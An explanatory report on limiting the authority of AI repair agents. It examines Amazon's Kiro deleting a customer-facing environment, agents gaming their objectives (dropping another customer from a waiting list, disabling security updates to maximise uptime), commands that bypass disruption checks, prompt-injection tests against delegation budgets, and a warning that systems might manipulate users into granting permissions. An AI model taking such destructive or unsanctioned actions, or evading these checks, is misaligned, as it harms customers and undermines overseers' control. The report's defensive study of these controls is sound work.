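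## What changes when the optimiser is an AI agent?

Limits on the imagined scheduler are easy to write because it can only switch servers on and off. Suppose the company also hands its overnight repairs to an AI agent, which combines a language model with software that runs the commands the model proposes. The model starts by reading a fault report, and the software adds each command's result to the text the model reads before proposing the next one. Such an agent might restart a program, edit a configuration file, redirect traffic, or delete and rebuild a group of servers.

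Nobody can list an AI agent's plans in advance. Muruaga (2026) points out in *Bounded Agents* that the sequence of commands depends on what the model reads along the way, including documents and messages from other programs. Engineers therefore cannot check an agent beforehand the way the Kivi team checked Kubernetes controllers.

Agents also often work with permissions designed for people. A senior engineer may be able to delete a production database because her company relies on her to know when not to. An agent using her account has the same power without her experience of that database, and can issue commands faster than she can read them.

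Agents sometimes reach their goals in ways their users did not intend, which researchers call specification gaming. ASD's ACSC (2026), the Australian government's cyber security centre, described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to complete a user's request. The user had not approved this, and the agent could not undo it. The incident was small, but it is a clearer example of an optimiser pursuing its objective too hard than any of the cloud outages.

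### Which limits still work

All five measures of authority still apply to an agent, but engineers have to define them by how the agent's commands affect the system, because they cannot predict which commands it will issue.

| Measure | What an agent requires |
|---|---|
| Size | The limit has to count the servers affected, because one command can delete them all |
| Rate | Every tool that the agent can use has to draw on the same allowance |
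| Scope | The agent needs its own account, with access to one building, instead of an engineer's account |
| Repetition | The count has to include any other agents it starts, and continue when it begins a new session |
| Lowest state | The floor holds whatever the plan is, provided that no command bypasses the check |

The condition in the last row is hard to meet. A program can bypass a Kubernetes disruption budget by deleting pods directly instead of requesting their eviction. An agent that tries one command after another until something works may find such a workaround even if nobody intended it to.

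The five measures miss some kinds of harm. Deleting backups has no immediate effect that users would notice, but it can make a later failure permanent. Two commands that are harmless separately can be ruinous together, such as switching off the backups and then emptying a database. A company therefore also needs rules that account for whether an action can be reversed and that forbid certain combinations of actions.

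### Kiro and the deleted environment

In December 2025, Amazon engineers reportedly let Kiro, a coding agent that the company sells and also uses itself, make changes to a system that customers use to manage their AWS costs. According to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report, Kiro's chosen repair was to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed. The Financial Times relied on four people familiar with the matter.

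Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected one service, Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. It argued that the misconfigured role could have caused the same trouble with any developer tool or a manual change. In its reply, Amazon did not mention a deletion or say how long the interruption lasted.

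According to a repost of the newspaper's text, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Employees said the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the user and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineers had also not needed a second person's approval, which Amazon normally requires.

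The agent may have made a bad decision, since an engineer with the same permissions would probably have looked for a smaller change before deleting an environment that customers were using. A person may also have made a mistake by giving the agent more access than the job needed. The agent's decision would explain why the deletion happened, and the permissions would explain why it was possible. Neither side has published the engineer's instructions or the agent's log, so outsiders cannot tell whether this was hard optimisation or a person's command carried out with too much access.

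Amazon introduced mandatory peer review and staff training after the incident, according to the Financial Times' *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (2026). These measures make sense on either reading. Employees also told the newspaper that an earlier outage had involved another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

The same disagreement came up in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that internal Amazon documents had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that this reference had disappeared before the meeting where staff were to discuss the incidents. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI. It attributed that incident to a user error that its systems had allowed to have "broader impact than it should have".

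### GuardedAct: simulating a repair before running it

A second person can check an agent's plan, but may be slow or may miss the danger. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that does part of the checking. The system, GuardedAct, repairs applications made of many small services that call one another.

1. The system collects a diagnosis of the fault, a map of which services depend on which, and recent measurements.
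2. A language model proposes a ranked list of repairs. It may choose only from five types: restarting a service, draining it, shifting traffic, limiting the rate of requests, and restoring an earlier configuration.
3. A simulator replays the last five minutes of measurements on a simplified copy of the application, applies the repair, and follows its effects for 60 simulated seconds.
4. A gate runs the repair automatically or sends it to a person.

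The simulator counts a service as degraded while its slowest requests take over 50% longer than before, or its error rate is more than five percentage points higher. The share of the simulated minute that the service spends in this condition becomes its probability of degradation, p. Each service also has a weight, w, based on its traffic. The blast radius of a repair is the sum over all services within three steps of the one under repair:

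B = Σ w·p.

| Service | Traffic weight | Probability of degradation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| Third | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Total | | | 0.37 |

Here the third service is degraded for the whole simulated minute but adds only 0.20 to the total because it has little traffic. A service with little traffic can still be vital, as login systems and backup services often are, so the total can be moderate even when the loss is serious.

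### Why a relative score sets no limit on harm

GuardedAct labels each repair as low, medium or high risk by comparing its score with those from 50 past incidents. The lowest third of past scores defines low risk, and roughly the highest third defines high risk. Suppose a company has had severe incidents and a third of its past scores are below 0.4. A repair that scores 0.37 is low risk there. At a company with milder incidents, where two-thirds of past scores are below 0.2, the same repair is high risk, although it would do the same damage. If a company's incidents get worse and it recalibrates the labels, repairs that do more damage will count as low risk.

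The gate does not use the labels in its formula. It calculates a "rollback confidence",

1 − (B / Bmax)·(1 − r),

where Bmax is the highest blast radius among the repairs proposed during the incident and r is a score for how easily engineers can reverse that type of repair. By default, repairs with a confidence of at least 0.6 run automatically. The last column of the table follows from the formula.

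| Type of repair | r | Runs automatically if its blast radius is |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring a configuration | 0.90 | Anything |
| Limiting requests | 0.45 | At most 73% of the highest |
| Shifting traffic | 0.30 | At most 57% of the highest |
| Draining | 0.20 | At most 50% of the highest |
| Restarting | 0.10 | At most 44% of the highest |

Confidence at this gate is also relative to the worst proposal. If a restart scores 0.37 and the worst proposal scores 0.5, the restart's confidence is 0.33 and it goes to a person. If the model adds a terrible proposal that scores 1, the same restart's confidence rises to 0.67 and it runs automatically. Restoring a configuration always passes because its confidence cannot fall below 0.9, yet going back to an earlier version can cause an outage, as it did at Azure in 2012.

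An absolute limit would close this gap. The company could send every repair that scores above 0.25 to a person, whatever else is on the list, and forbid any repair that degrades the login system. It would also need a cumulative limit, because the gate scores each repair separately and ten repairs that each score 0.1 would all pass.

### What the GuardedAct tests found

Cai and colleagues caused five kinds of fault in a test application, a social network running in 30 pods, and repeated each one 100 times. They compared GuardedAct with a fixed list of repairs and with the same language model acting without the simulator or the gate.

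| | Model acts freely | Fixed list of repairs | Model limited to five types | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered within five minutes | 64% | 66% | 78% | 87.4% |
| Healthy services that the repair degraded | 25.6% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Average recovery time | 59.6 s | 60.0 s | 52.6 s | 61.4 s |
| Repairs sent to a person | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35% |

Limiting the model to five types of repair accounts for more than half of the reduction in damage, from 25.6% to 14.2%. This authority limit is very simple and needs no simulator. The remaining reduction required people to handle about a third of the repairs, and Cai and colleagues do not explain who reviewed them or how. An average recovery time of about a minute would be hard to achieve if an engineer had to be woken to review a repair.

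Some of the results are hard to reconcile. Removing the gate lowered the recovery rate by 14 to 20 percentage points, which the researchers attribute to risky repairs that caused new failures. But when they kept the gate and lowered its threshold to 0.3, many more repairs ran automatically and recovery rose to 94%. Recovery would then have to drop steeply somewhere between that threshold and no gate, and the paper doesn't explain why it would.

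The test used a model about as capable as GPT-4, several generations behind those of 2026, and covered a single application. GuardedAct also depends on a complete map of the services and a correct diagnosis. If the diagnosis is wrong about which service is at fault, a repair can pass the simulation and run without fixing the problem. Unlike the shields and barrier functions that engineers use for learning controllers, GuardedAct has no proof of safety, even for a simplified model of the system.

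### Budgets that shrink with each delegation

An agent may start other agents and give them parts of its task. If each new agent receives a fresh allowance, the first one can exceed its own limit by delegating. Muruaga's design prevents this with a budget that can only shrink as authority passes down the chain. Software outside the agents tracks the budget, which covers total blast radius, irreversible effects, the length of the chain and computing use, among other things.

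Engineers give every resource a blast-radius value between 0 and 1 in advance. An agent may use a resource only if the resource's value is no more than the agent's ceiling minus the amount already used. Suppose the first agent has a ceiling of 0.8 and has used 0.3, which leaves 0.5. It starts a second agent with a ceiling of 0.6. The 0.3 already used also counts against the second agent's ceiling, so the second agent has 0.3 left and cannot use a database valued at 0.4, although the first agent could. If the second agent's count began at zero, it would have 0.6 left, more than the agent that created it.

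Muruaga proves that no agent in a chain can reach more than the one before it. Along the chain, ceilings never rise, the amount spent never falls, and the list of permitted resources never grows. The proof covers only a single chain. If an agent starts three others at once, they need a shared running total, or each could spend the same remaining 0.3. Filtered controllers that share a power supply have the same problem.

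The records also last for only one session, so Muruaga acknowledges that an attacker can split a forbidden combination of actions between two sessions. Boeing's original MCAS had a similar weakness, because it regained its full allowance every time it reset.

The software worked as Muruaga intended in all 99 of his delegation scenarios, which had chains of two to eight steps. He also ran 609 tests in which he inserted an attacker's command into an agent's work, as if someone had taken over the model. The safeguards stopped every attempt to steal data, whereas 75% to 100% succeeded without them, depending on the type of attack. The success rate of destructive attacks fell from 38.6% to 4.0%. In separate tests, the safeguards lowered agents' completion rate on ordinary tasks by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve some actions, and by 13.9 points when nobody could.

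These results show that software outside the model can enforce such rules, but Muruaga has not tested whether the budgets prevent outages. The budgets also do not help an agent choose the right action from those it is allowed to take. On another benchmark, 60.4% of attacks that needed only one harmful command still succeeded, because the command was within the agent's permissions. A budget would have stopped a deletion like the one at Amazon only if engineers had given the environment a high enough value beforehand.

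### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, propose a way to decide what authority an AI system should have. They argue that researchers do not yet understand well enough how a system's abilities and tendencies lead to a loss of control, so companies and governments should manage three things outside the system.

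The deployment context is the system's task and environment. The imagined company's repair agent works on live servers, so the company should trace how a mistake could spread to other systems. Affordances are the actions the environment makes possible, such as deleting servers with a command. The company should remove that command if repairs do not need it. Permissions determine which of the remaining actions the agent may take, and whether it needs approval.

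Stix and colleagues base the proposal on reasoning and report no trial of it. The GuardedAct experiment offers some support for one part of the proposal, since limiting the model to five types of repair cut the damage by almost half. Narrow permissions may be harder to maintain than to set. Stix and colleagues expect economic pressure to grant AI systems more permissions, and warn that future systems might manipulate users into granting them. Pressure to use AI tools already exists. Amazon had set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, according to the Financial Times.

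### The outages of November 2026

Within several days in November 2026, Microsoft's email failed, the FAA halted flights across the United States, and JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and an internal National Security Agency network had outages. Some people suspected that AI was involved. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* collects the explanations that companies and agencies gave at the time.

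| Organisation | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | A hidden defect that overwhelmed servers under certain loads |
| FAA | A data overload and instability after the installation of a new router |
| JPMorgan Chase | An internal software bug |
| Apple | An unspecified internal update |
| NSA | A temporary fault during routine maintenance |

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, ruled out a cyberattack and coordinated action by another country. He said many organisations were patching and upgrading vulnerable old systems. Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, said the FAA's new AI tool, SMART, had played no role in the halt to flights. But four days after the halt, he also said the root cause was still unclear. Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue, asked how organisations that did not know the cause could already exclude an attack.

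Senator Mark Warner suggested that AI plays an indirect role by finding weaknesses in so many systems, so quickly, that companies and agencies have to patch them immediately, often many at the same time. He said this strains systems not built for such rapid change. This is plausible, because an urgent security patch is a strong reason to skip a staged rollout. But people and ordinary tools could be making these changes, so Warner's account does not require an agent to have acted wrongly. None of the five explanations includes an urgent security patch, although Apple's update and the FAA's router were both changes to a working system.

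T.J. Marlin, who runs a company that sells AI safeguards, called pure coincidence "statistically improbable" and suspected a shared supplier, update or dependency. Rob Karas, an official at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said his team had compared the previous week's outages with those of the preceding 52 weeks and found only a small increase (MeriTalk, 2026). This makes a common cause less likely, but a count of outages doesn't measure their size, and Karas agreed that the flight halt and Microsoft's failure were big events. As of 18 November, neither report contained evidence that an AI agent or AI-driven patching had caused any of the outages.

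### What official guidance asks of operators

Governments had already advised operators of power stations, water works and factories to restrict AI. CISA wrote the main document, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), with agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. In May 2026, CISA and most of the same partners followed it with guidance on AI agents in ordinary computer systems (CISA, 2026).

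| | Industrial control, December 2025 | AI agents, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Limit active control by AI unless a person is involved | Never grant broad or unrestricted access |
| Suitable tasks | Language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions | Only low-risk tasks that are not sensitive |
| If the AI fails | Return to conventional automation or manual control | Put reversibility and containing risk before efficiency |

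The earlier document is more specific about keeping AI away from the equipment. CISA advises operators to send data out to the AI system without giving it permanent access to the control network. A system that can only read exported data cannot open a valve, whatever plan it produces. Where AI changes the control logic, operators should set safety thresholds, check other sensors and add points where a person can step in, because a problem can grow before anyone notices it. They should also log the AI's actions under an identity separate from any human user's. That would make it easier to tell an agent's decision from an engineer's, which outsiders cannot do in the Kiro case.

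The later guidance deals more directly with objectives and delegation. ASD's ACSC, which co-wrote it, gives the example of an agent that disables security updates to avoid restarts because its goal is to maximise a system's uptime. The guidance warns that an agent may take extreme actions if nobody enforces clear boundaries, and that one agent's error can spread to others that rely on its output. It also criticises systems that check permissions only when they start, because an earlier approval can go out of date, as the check in Amazon's DynamoDB software did. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the guidance's advice to introduce agents gradually, beginning with clearly defined low-risk tasks.

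According to its disclaimer, CISA's December document imposes no requirements, and any action under it is voluntary. It leaves operators to choose their own thresholds for switching back from AI to conventional control. Binding duties come from other rules, such as NERC's requirement for certified grid operators. That rule puts a qualified person in the control room but does not limit how much an agent may change before that person reacts.
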